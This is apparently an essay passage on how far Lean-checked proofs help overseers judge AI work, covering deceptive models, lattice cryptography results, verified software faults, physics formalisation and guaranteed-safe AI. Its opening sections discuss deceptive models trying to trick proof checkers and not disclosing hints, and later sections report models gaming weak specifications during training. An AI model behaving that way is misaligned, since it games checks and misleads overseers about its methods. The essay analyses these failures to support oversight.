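A valid proof tells an overseer little about whether the model is honest. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model and a deceptive one would each deliver a valid proof of some theorem 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the proof multiplies the odds of deception by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the chance stays at 10%. The equal rates are an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the checker rejects invalid proofs from both models, which gives a deceptive model that wants people to use it a strong reason to submit valid ones.

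An attempt to trick the checker is much more informative than a valid proof. If a deceptive model submits a file that attempts this 1% of the time and an honest model 0.01% of the time, one such file raises the probability that the model is deceptive from 10% to about 92%. Honest models may submit these files more often than that, since training can make a model exploit a bug without any intention to deceive, as may have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Even so, an overseer who wants to learn about the model should keep the rejected files.

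A valid proof of a hard theorem shows that the process that produced it was capable of finding it, but that process may have included helpers, restarts, thousands of failed steps and a person who knew where to look.

### Whether the kernel supervises the process

Kernel checking seems to be both process-based and outcome-based supervision. The kernel checks every step of the proof, but developers who use the result to train a model usually give it a single reward for the whole file.

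Kernel checking is process-based supervision of the proof, and stricter than any human or learned judge of steps, but it is outcome-based supervision of the model, because the proof is the outcome of the model's work. If the checker is correct, an accepted Lean proof has no wrong steps. The model gets the same reward however many wrong steps there were in the chain of thought that came before the proof.

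A developer could make the reward more fine-grained by giving credit for each tactic that Lean accepts, but that would still be feedback on the written proof. It also might not help much, since a tactic can be valid without helping to complete the proof.

None of this matters for the theorem, but it does matter when the same model answers questions that Lean can't check, because the overseer then cares what habits the training produced. Rewarding accepted proofs should favour some good habits, since a model that keeps losing track of its assumptions will rarely finish a long proof. It doesn't similarly encourage honesty, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model describes its methods truthfully, admits that it guessed, or mentions that it found the proof in an old paper.

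*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He predicts that the methods behind the proof will generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This prediction is about ability, but whether a model is honest about its own reasoning is hard to test. The prediction could therefore be right without giving an overseer any reason to think the model is honest.

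To test whether rewarding a model for proofs changes how it behaves outside mathematics, one could train two copies, reward only one of them for accepted proofs, and compare them on other tasks. Anthropic's hint experiments, which check whether a model mentions the hints it used, would suit this comparison. DeepSeek's R1 was rewarded in training for correct final answers and usually failed to mention the hints, so rewarding verifiable results doesn't guarantee openness, though rewarding complete proofs might have a different effect. Without such results for a particular model, an overseer shouldn't count its proofs as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

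### What the lattice theorems left open

An overseer who cares only about the theorem still has to work out which theorem the prover chose to present, what the prover left out, and what the theorem implies in practice. All three questions came up on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers presenting AI-discovered results about lattice cryptography, with proofs in Lean.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, such as solving a large system of equations when each equation contains a small random error. Cryptographers therefore use lattices in new encryption systems meant to replace those that a quantum computer could break. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which consist of k blocks of size n with an algebraic pattern that speeds up calculations.

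Anthropic's main theorem is about a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time is n^O(log n), which eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. The "O" hides a constant, and for practical purposes the constant is crucial. Suppose the time is 2 to the power c × (log₂ n)². These are illustrative figures:

| Block size n | Time if c = 1 | Time if c = 20 | An attack taking 2ⁿ steps |
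|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^1,280 | 2^256 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^2,880 | 2^4,096 |

Both values of c are consistent with the theorem. At n = 256, the size used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, one value would make the new attack alarming, and the other would make it much less efficient than the 2ⁿ attack.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already far beyond practical reach. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and produce this estimate, which Lean did not check. CIRG also notes that the theorem's speedup appears as n grows, whereas the standards reach higher security levels by increasing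 k and leaving n at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that other details, such as the size of the random errors, have a large effect on whether an attack succeeds.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the resources needed to break these systems. An attack that needs fewer may exist, and CIRG expects improvements in the near future. A proof that an attack works in principle therefore doesn't establish whether the standards are broken or safe.

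In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo, who co-wrote the 1979 critique of program proofs, asks whether Lean checked everything in the papers. He warns that formal correctness doesn't establish "equivalence to every published claim" and links to a file called "departures" in Anthropic's repository.

Omissions are harder to deal with because the overseer has to trust the prover again. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But no kernel can check a report of an unsuccessful search. Its value depends on how hard Anthropic looked and whether it disclosed everything it found. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share what they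 tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each.

Published theorems may also be only part of what AI companies know. On 2 December, US officials revealed that multiple AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. An overseer would not learn about these discoveries by verifying every line of Anthropic's Lean files.

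The practical advice also rested on judgement, because how much to hurry is a question about risk, and the theorem has only a limited bearing on that. Ryan recommended that people already using the standards do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys could introduce mistakes. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new systems, since the old ones would take far fewer quantum resources to break, and choosing the highest security level that each application can support. On 3 December NIST (2026), the agency that sets the standards, said it was still confident in them and urged organisations to speed up the move "aggressively". They all agreed that the attack doesn't break the standards today.

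### Certified but not understood

Cryptographers can't judge whether somebody will improve the lattice attack unless they understand why it works. So the loss of understanding that worries many mathematicians can matter to an overseer too.

The Riemann proof, which not even Alpöge could fully explain, is the extreme case. On the day the proof was released, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that an idealised fluid without friction can develop infinite velocities, written up in a paper that people can read. A similar result for fluids with friction ranked second, because its strategy is broadly clear but the paper needs proper rewriting. The Riemann proof came last. All three came with Lean proofs, so the ranking does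 not reflect how well a machine can check them.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, explain the difference by distinguishing two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, so the two tended to come together. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, which De Toffoli and Duede call an answer but not yet a solution. They think the opposite failure, insight without a complete proof, is at least as serious. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s contained major insights, but critics complained that its incomplete proofs blocked others' progress.

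How much is lost depends on why people wanted the theorem. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) observed that a solution would do little for weather forecasting or other applications, because engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work. The problem was valuable mainly as a source of new methods, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

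In April 2026 the mathematician David Bessis imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof within a year. The real proof had over eight times as many lines, and Bessis recalled his scenario three days after it appeared, in *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026). Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Bessis objects to the way AI companies use Lean, because people can't always follow the resulting proofs and so may lose the insight that a new proof normally brings.

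One reply is that explanation can come after certification. François Charton, an engineer at AxiomMath, tells Physics World that one can translate a Lean proof back into a sketch and lemmas that a mathematician can work with. This has already started for the Riemann hypothesis. The day after the release, Rubinstein had a 164-page draft guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with the help of three AI systems, and a day later it had grown to 265 pages. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and the inequality to thirteen statements in classical language. It doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so it is far from a complete explanation. But its readers can be confident that a proof exists, which is unusual for an unfinished draft.

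In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, argues that formalising mathematics is itself a way of understanding it. This is convincing for a person who works through an argument and has to decide how to define everything, but it doesn't apply to someone who receives 17 million uncommented lines from a model.

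The reply is weak because it depends on somebody wanting to write the explanation. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes announcing a theorem at the end of a conference talk and never writing down the proof. Bessis hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks claiming the result removed the incentive. A certified proof may have the same effect, since whoever explains it can no longer be the first to prove the theorem. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, therefore proposes that universities give original explanations the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems.

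## Proofs about software

Few people read the source code of the programs they rely on. They mainly want to know that the programs work, so it matters less to them than to a mathematician if nobody understands the proof. Programs are also the easiest things outside pure mathematics to prove theorems about, because they are already written in a formal language.

### What the theorem links

A proof about a program needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do, and a semantics, which is a formal definition of what each instruction does. The theorem is that the program, under that semantics, meets the specification for every permitted input.

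Lean is a programming language too, so a program written in Lean already has a formal meaning. For a program in another language, someone has to write out that language's rules in the proof assistant or translate the program. Aeneas, which Breitner used for con-ron, translates Rust programs into Lean.

A proof can miss a bug if it uses the wrong semantics for the programming language. To find the midpoint between two positions in a list, programmers used to write (lo + hi) / 2, which is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but Java's standard integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1.2 billion and hi is 1.4 billion, the sum wraps around to a negative number, and the midpoint is negative too. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues recount in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that Java's own binary search had this bug for nearly a decade. A proof that treated Java's integers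 as ordinary whole numbers would have missed it.

A weak specification can hide much more. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and we specify only that the output is in order. Here is a program with a valid proof:

`def sort (l : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []`

`theorem sort_ordered (l : List ℕ) : (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil`

The program returns an empty list whatever the input. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one, which is trivially true of an empty list. We can try to repair the specification by adding requirements. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3]:

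| Specification | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It is also as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains exactly the numbers that occur in the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| The output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | None |

In Lean, the last version is:

`theorem sort_correct (l : List ℕ) : (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l`

`Perm` means that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Every list of numbers has only one ordered rearrangement, so this specification allows only one output for each input.

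AI models can learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for writing programs that passed the verifier of Dafny, a language designed for verification. The models' reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they met weak specifications without solving the intended problems. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and changed the training method, the improvement was smaller, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

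De Moura (2026) suggests in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a slow program that is obviously correct can also serve as the specification. The prover then writes a fast program and proves that the two always agree. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) does this with the 189 reference programs in Verina, a benchmark of short Lean functions. A fast program that just returned an empty list would fail immediately, but the fast program has to reproduce any mistake in the slow one.

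### Where verified systems went wrong

Researchers have tested several verified systems hard enough to show where the remaining faults are.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. In CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover, they found six bugs that made the compiler produce wrong code. One made it treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

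Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, about six years of processor time spent testing the development version found no wrong code.

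Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research prototypes keep copies of data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or arrive twice. Over more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, so half a request could crash the server. One of the eleven was a function generated from verified code that ran out of stack memory when a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.
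- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove its protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. Its developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the intended guarantee differently.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool reported that any program was correct if the prover crashed.

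None of the bugs found in the verified systems were in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Four unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, though these systems were larger and had many more users.

The most recent case is lean-zip. In an experiment that Kim Morrison ran at the organisation that develops Lean, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The main theorem covers all data under one gigabyte:

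`ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level) = .ok data`

This theorem would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged, so on its own it doesn't show that files get smaller or that other zlib programs can read them. De Moura's evidence for compatibility is that the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.

In April 2026 kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described having Claude attack lean-zip. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. About 105 million test runs exposed two faults:

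- To store n bytes, Lean's runtime (the code that supports every running Lean program) reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold.
- The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A 156-byte file claiming to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory. No theorem covered this part.

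The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Claude, unaware of the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

| System | Code without a proof | Runtime or processor model | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts Verdi's stack overflow as a runtime fault and leaves out CompCert's crashes, whose location Yang and colleagues don't give. None of the 26 faults contradicts a proved theorem. Most occurred where verified code interacts with a network, a file or a processor that doesn't behave as the proof assumes.

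Fonseca and colleagues explain that the proved parts did so well because a bug survives there only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a second one that hides it, whereas in unproved code one mistake is enough. An overseer should therefore find out which parts the theorems cover and test the rest, concentrating on the boundary between proved and unproved code. The test tools they built for this purpose detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

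### How far down to go

A proof about source code relies on everything that turns the source into a running program. For lean-zip, the trusted base includes Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the processor. Developers can shrink this list by proving more of it correct, but they can't prove all of it.

Amazon's proofs about Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, stay at a fairly abstract level. According to Tan, the company has a Lean specification and tests the production version, written in Rust, against it. Others use a verified compiler, so that a proof about the source also applies to the compiled code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents moved one such compiler, CompCert, to Lean in six weeks. This could bring the compiler's proof and proofs about programs into one system.

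AI agents can also skip the compiler. A researcher at zkSecurity has them write instructions for RISC-V processors directly and prove them correct in Lean. This is harder for larger programs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes trying to prove that fast machine-level code matched slower Lean functions, using Amazon's formal model of a common type of processor. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several AI models could extend it to larger ones.

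Even at this level, the proof is about a model of the processor, and the model can be wrong, as CompCert's was. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, tests CompCert against other compilers partly for this reason. A proof also can't rule out a faulty chip.

Extending the proofs to lower layers might have prevented the four faults in the runtime or processor-model column. Preventing the 17 in unproved code would have meant extending the proofs to the program's parsers and network code. The comparison is rough, because Fonseca and colleagues didn't look for bugs in operating systems or hardware. Still, developers with limited time would probably do better to cover the whole program before the layers beneath it.

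### Proofs and tests

Developers usually judge AI-written code by running tests. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should also require proofs, because tests easily miss rare failures. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. A proof has no such sampling error. De Moura adds that tests don't catch a wrong assumption that they share with the code.

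To show that this affects real software, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six known bugs in Python libraries. The faulty code had passed the libraries' own tests, but Lean could prove that it violated the specifications. One function was supposed to produce the derangements of a list, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original. The new specification required every accepted candidate to be a derangement. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a function that rejected every candidate would also meet this specification.

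These cases are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers already knew about each bug when they wrote its specification, and someone with the same knowledge could have written a test that caught it. The researchers also chose the six cases from about 20 attempts.

In a larger experiment, Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for Verina's 189 tasks and then prove them correct. Claude succeeded on 15.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 on 18.5%. On more than half, the program passed the tests but the model could neither prove nor disprove that it was correct. No program that passed the tests was found to be wrong, and the researchers accept that most were probably correct. The experiment therefore shows that these models were poor at writing proofs, but it doesn't show how often incorrect programs pass tests.

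The general argument still seems right for software where rare failures have serious consequences. Tests remain necessary, which Amrollahi and colleagues don't dispute. Tests found the faults in CompCert and lean-zip because running a program also exercises the parts that the proof doesn't cover.

### What AI systems can prove about code

Proving things about code used to take a great deal of work. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating system kernel, took about ten times as long as designing and writing the software, according to a post on ImperialViolet. The same post describes having several AI models prove four detailed properties of a table used in decompression, which took them about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

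Benchmark results have improved just as quickly. *P³* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 4.7 could write both the program and the proof for 68.8% of Verina's tasks, or 74.6% if it planned them together. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver, a system that splits a proof among many agents. EasyProver settled every Verina task, though it worked from a fixed statement and didn't have to write the program.

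| Benchmark | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 short functions | All settled |
| AlgoVeri | 77 classical algorithms | All settled |
| NTP4VC | 600 conditions from industrial verification | 588 proved, 9 refuted |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean | 1,054 proved |
| Vero | 43 whole code repositories | 27 completed |

EasyProver produced all these results except the last. "Settled" includes refutations, which show the statement was false. An earlier system, Harmonic's Aristotle, settled 183 Verina tasks by proving 160 and refuting 23, so a high score doesn't mean all the programs were correct.

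AEGIS is harder because its programs have loops, changing data and numbers of limited size. The prover has to show, for instance, that no sum overflows. EasyProver had 30 minutes per statement, and more time might have helped.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole repositories, giving them up to 90 minutes to write all the code in each one and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The code may violate any specification left unproved. The agents did well on isolated facts but often failed to find the shared properties that many proofs needed. Today's frontier models are newer than GPT-5.5.

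*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents have proved every theorem in another benchmark, at a median cost of about a dollar each. It does not settle how well the agents will do on customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch. As proofs become cheaper, writing specifications will account for more of the total cost.

### Properties that are hard to specify

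Most specifications relate a program's output to its input and leave out the time and memory it uses. A program that tried every rearrangement of a list until it found an ordered one would satisfy `sort_correct`, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications and was easier to prove correct.

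If an encryption program takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the program. Developers can specify that the running time must not depend on the key, but de Moura notes that proving this requires a lower-level model that includes timing and memory access.

Programs that do several things at once are hard to prove correct because their steps can interleave in a huge number of ways. None of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied used multiple threads, and Vero leaves out concurrent protocols because they were hard to translate into Lean at a manageable size. Some can still be verified, though. De Moura describes Veil, a Lean-based tool that verified a protocol for reaching agreement among any number of computers.

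It is also hard to know whether a specification is complete. Vero lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to meet, but such a proof can't reveal a missing requirement. Fonseca and colleagues suggest damaging the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet. For one function, it needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find a change that removed the protection against duplicates and still passed. Such a change points to a missing requirement, but someone has to decide whether the requirement belongs in the specification.

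People don't agree on what some software should do. A spam filter has to judge which messages are unwanted, and no formula defines "unwanted". De Moura makes a similar point about medical devices, voting systems and AI safety monitors, whose specifications "encode values". Publishing a formal specification lets people see the choices in it and argue about them.

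## Proofs about physics and physical systems

Proving a theorem about a gas, a bridge or a refrigerator requires first describing it mathematically, because physical systems don't come with written rules as programming languages do. The theorem then applies to the real object only if the fifth premise holds, that the theorem's assumptions are true of the world. A kernel can't check that premise, so the evidence for it must come from observation and measurement. The premise failed in a small way for CompCert, whose model of the PowerPC processor was incomplete.

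### A gas law in Lean

If a fixed amount of gas stays at the same temperature, its pressure times its volume stays the same too, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. This is Boyle's law. It follows from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. In Lean:

```
theorem boyle {S : Type} (P V n T : S → ℝ) (R : ℝ)
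    (gas : ∀ s, P s * V s = n s * R * T s)
    (closed : ∀ s t, n s = n t)
    (isothermal : ∀ s t, T s = T t) :
    ∀ s t, P s * V s = P t * V t := by
  intro s t
  rw [gas s, gas t, closed s t, isothermal s t]
```

S is the set of states the gas can be in. The three named hypotheses are that the ideal gas law holds in every state, that no gas enters or leaves, and that the temperature never changes. The proof replaces PV with nRT in both states, and the two sides are equal because n and T are the same in both.

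If a mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C is compressed from 25 litres to half a litre at constant temperature, Boyle's law predicts a pressure of about 50 bar. Van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 40 bar. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply because dense carbon dioxide doesn't satisfy the hypothesis `gas`.

The theorem applies to no real gas, since none obeys the ideal gas law exactly. One can allow for the deviation by proving instead that if PV is always within δ of nRT, then PV differs between any two states by at most 2δ. An experimenter can test that hypothesis over a range of pressures, whereas no measurement could confirm an exact equation.

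### Hidden assumptions in chemistry

*Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) proves Boyle's law and several other textbook results in an older version of Lean. Its definition of an ideal gas includes the ideal gas law, so a reader who looked only at the theorem's own hypotheses and its list of axioms would miss the main physical assumption.

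Stating Boyle's law formally also required care with word order. The law requires one number k such that PV = k in every state. If we say instead that in every state there is a number k such that PV = k, the statement is true of any gas, because k can change from state to state.

Another of their proofs is about Langmuir's model of how gas molecules stick to a surface. In equilibrium, molecules land on empty sites as fast as they leave occupied ones, and the fraction of occupied sites can be derived from this. The usual derivation divides by several quantities without comment. Lean did not accept this until Bobbin and colleagues added hypotheses that certain quantities aren't zero. Their manuscript also contained a typing error in an equation, which the reviewers missed and a reader later spotted. Here too, the formal proof was valid despite the error in the written one.

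A more interesting gap came up in Brunauer, Emmett and Teller's 1938 theory (BET), which lets molecules pile up in layers. In their formula, the volume of gas on the surface becomes infinite at a certain pressure. They took this to be the saturation pressure, where the gas condenses, because the volume should become infinite there too. Bobbin and colleagues point out that this argument works only if a constant C in the formula is at least 1. If C is 0.5, for instance, the formula also becomes infinite at twice that pressure, and the argument doesn't show which of the two is the saturation pressure. Bobbin and colleagues explicitly assumed that it is the first.

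Lean sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the derivative does not exist, which caused a problem in proofs about moving bodies. If a body sits still, jumps instantly to a point one metre away, and sits still again, its velocity in Lean is 0 at every moment, including the moment of the jump. Bobbin and colleagues therefore had to require that the position changes smoothly before they could derive the usual equations for constant acceleration.

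These proofs did not make the theories more accurate. When one of the researchers described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". Bobbin and colleagues agree, and stress that their verification "does not extend to the external world".

### An error in particle physics

The largest physics library in Lean began as HepLean, which Tooby-Smith introduced in *HepLean* (2024) with material from three areas of particle physics. It later became PhysLean and is now called Physlib, after merging with a library on quantum information. Its contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do when they write a paper, and prove what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms. Someone can later derive that starting point from something more basic.

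In 2026 a formalization in Lean exposed an error in a widely cited physics paper. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of fields involved in giving other particles their mass, and a popular extension adds a second. The potential is the energy associated with each combination of field values. It must have a lower limit, or the fields could keep falling to lower energies forever. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for whether a potential has a lower limit. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) proves that the test can give the wrong answer.

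Apart from the case where both fields are zero, one can write the potential as

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where K is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields, and k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) is a point in a ball of radius 1 that describes how the two doublets relate to each other. For a fixed k, this is a parabola in K. It has a lower limit if J₄(k) is positive, or if J₄(k) is 0 and J₂(k) isn't negative. The 2006 test was whether every k meets this condition.

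In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)², and every k passes. But when J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the parabola's minimum is −J₂²/(4J₄), which depends on k. On the surface of the ball near the point (1, 0, 0), this minimum is about −100 when k₂ is −0.1, about −10,000 when k₂ is −0.01, and about −1,000,000 when k₂ is −0.001. No single lower limit works for every k, although each k has its own. The mistake has the same form as the wrong version of Boyle's law, in which each state has its own constant k.

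The error does little damage, because the test fails only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler criterion that the error doesn't affect. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalisation has found in a physics paper. He had chosen the paper because it was mathematical and seemed unlikely to contain errors, and he worries that many others would fail the same scrutiny. One case is too few to estimate how many. But the paper had been a standard reference for twenty years, and he found no sign that anyone had noticed the error, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues described had not caught it.

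The correction is purely mathematical. Whether nature has a second Higgs doublet is a question for experiments.

### Judging physics by its answers

Most AI-written physics comes without a formal proof, so people often judge it by the final answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists and converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right for an average of under $3 each.

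At first Astra seemed to have done worse. When the researchers asked the specialists about several answers marked wrong, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. These errors were found because Astra's answers differed from the answer key. If Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist, its answer would have been marked correct.

Formal derivations could have exposed these errors without a second opinion, but they would have been hard to write for many of the problems. One problem is to find a property of a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and the expected solution simulates the flow numerically. Two others left some conventions unspecified, and someone would have had to settle them before stating the problems in Lean.

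*PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid. That is true, though a match with an independent calculation is still good evidence that the number is right. Formal proof wouldn't prevent every mistake that Chandra and colleagues saw. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker models used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. A kernel would accept a correct derivation from those formulas because it doesn't check whether they describe the right spacetime.

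### Guaranteed safe AI

An overseer may also want a guarantee about what an AI system will do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to provide one, even for a black-box system, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

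Suppose an AI system controls a refrigerator for vaccines, which must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. Let x be the refrigerator's temperature minus 5 °C. Each minute the controller halves x, and outside disturbances then add or remove at most 1 °C. If x is between −2 and 2, half of x is between −1 and 1, so after the disturbance x is still between −2 and 2. A refrigerator that starts in this range therefore stays between 3 °C and 7 °C forever, which is within the limits.

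| Component | In the refrigerator | Premises involved |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The controller halves x each minute, and disturbances change it by at most 1 °C | Assumptions true of the world |
| Safety specification | x stays between −3 and 3 | Statement as intended |
| Verifier | A proof that x stays between −2 and 2 | Right file checked, checker correct, logic and axioms sound |

Now someone props the door open, and warm air adds 2 °C a minute. Starting from 5 °C, the temperature rises to 7 °C, then 8 °C, then 8.5 °C, which is too warm. The proof is still valid, but the world model didn't include the open door.

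Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that world models include too much rather than too little. A model that allowed disturbances of 2 °C would cover the open door, but the controller fails the specification under that model, so the engineers would need a stronger controller. A more cautious model gives a guarantee that holds in more situations, but it makes the specification harder to meet.

The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is about 98.6% for a day but only about 0.5% for a year. The true probability may be much higher, since a minute in which the model is wrong needn't spoil the vaccines, but the proof wouldn't establish that. Someone also has to estimate ε from evidence about refrigerators.

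Dalrymple and colleagues accept that more complicated settings will need world models that AI systems help to write or learn from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models in a form that people can also analyse formally. Yu (2026) says in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions won't be enough, because errors can also enter through a system's sensors, memory, planning or actions.

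### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that such guarantees won't be available soon for the AI threats that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

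Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google's researchers needed several years to map just one-millionth of a human brain. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that biologists don't yet know what much of our RNA does.

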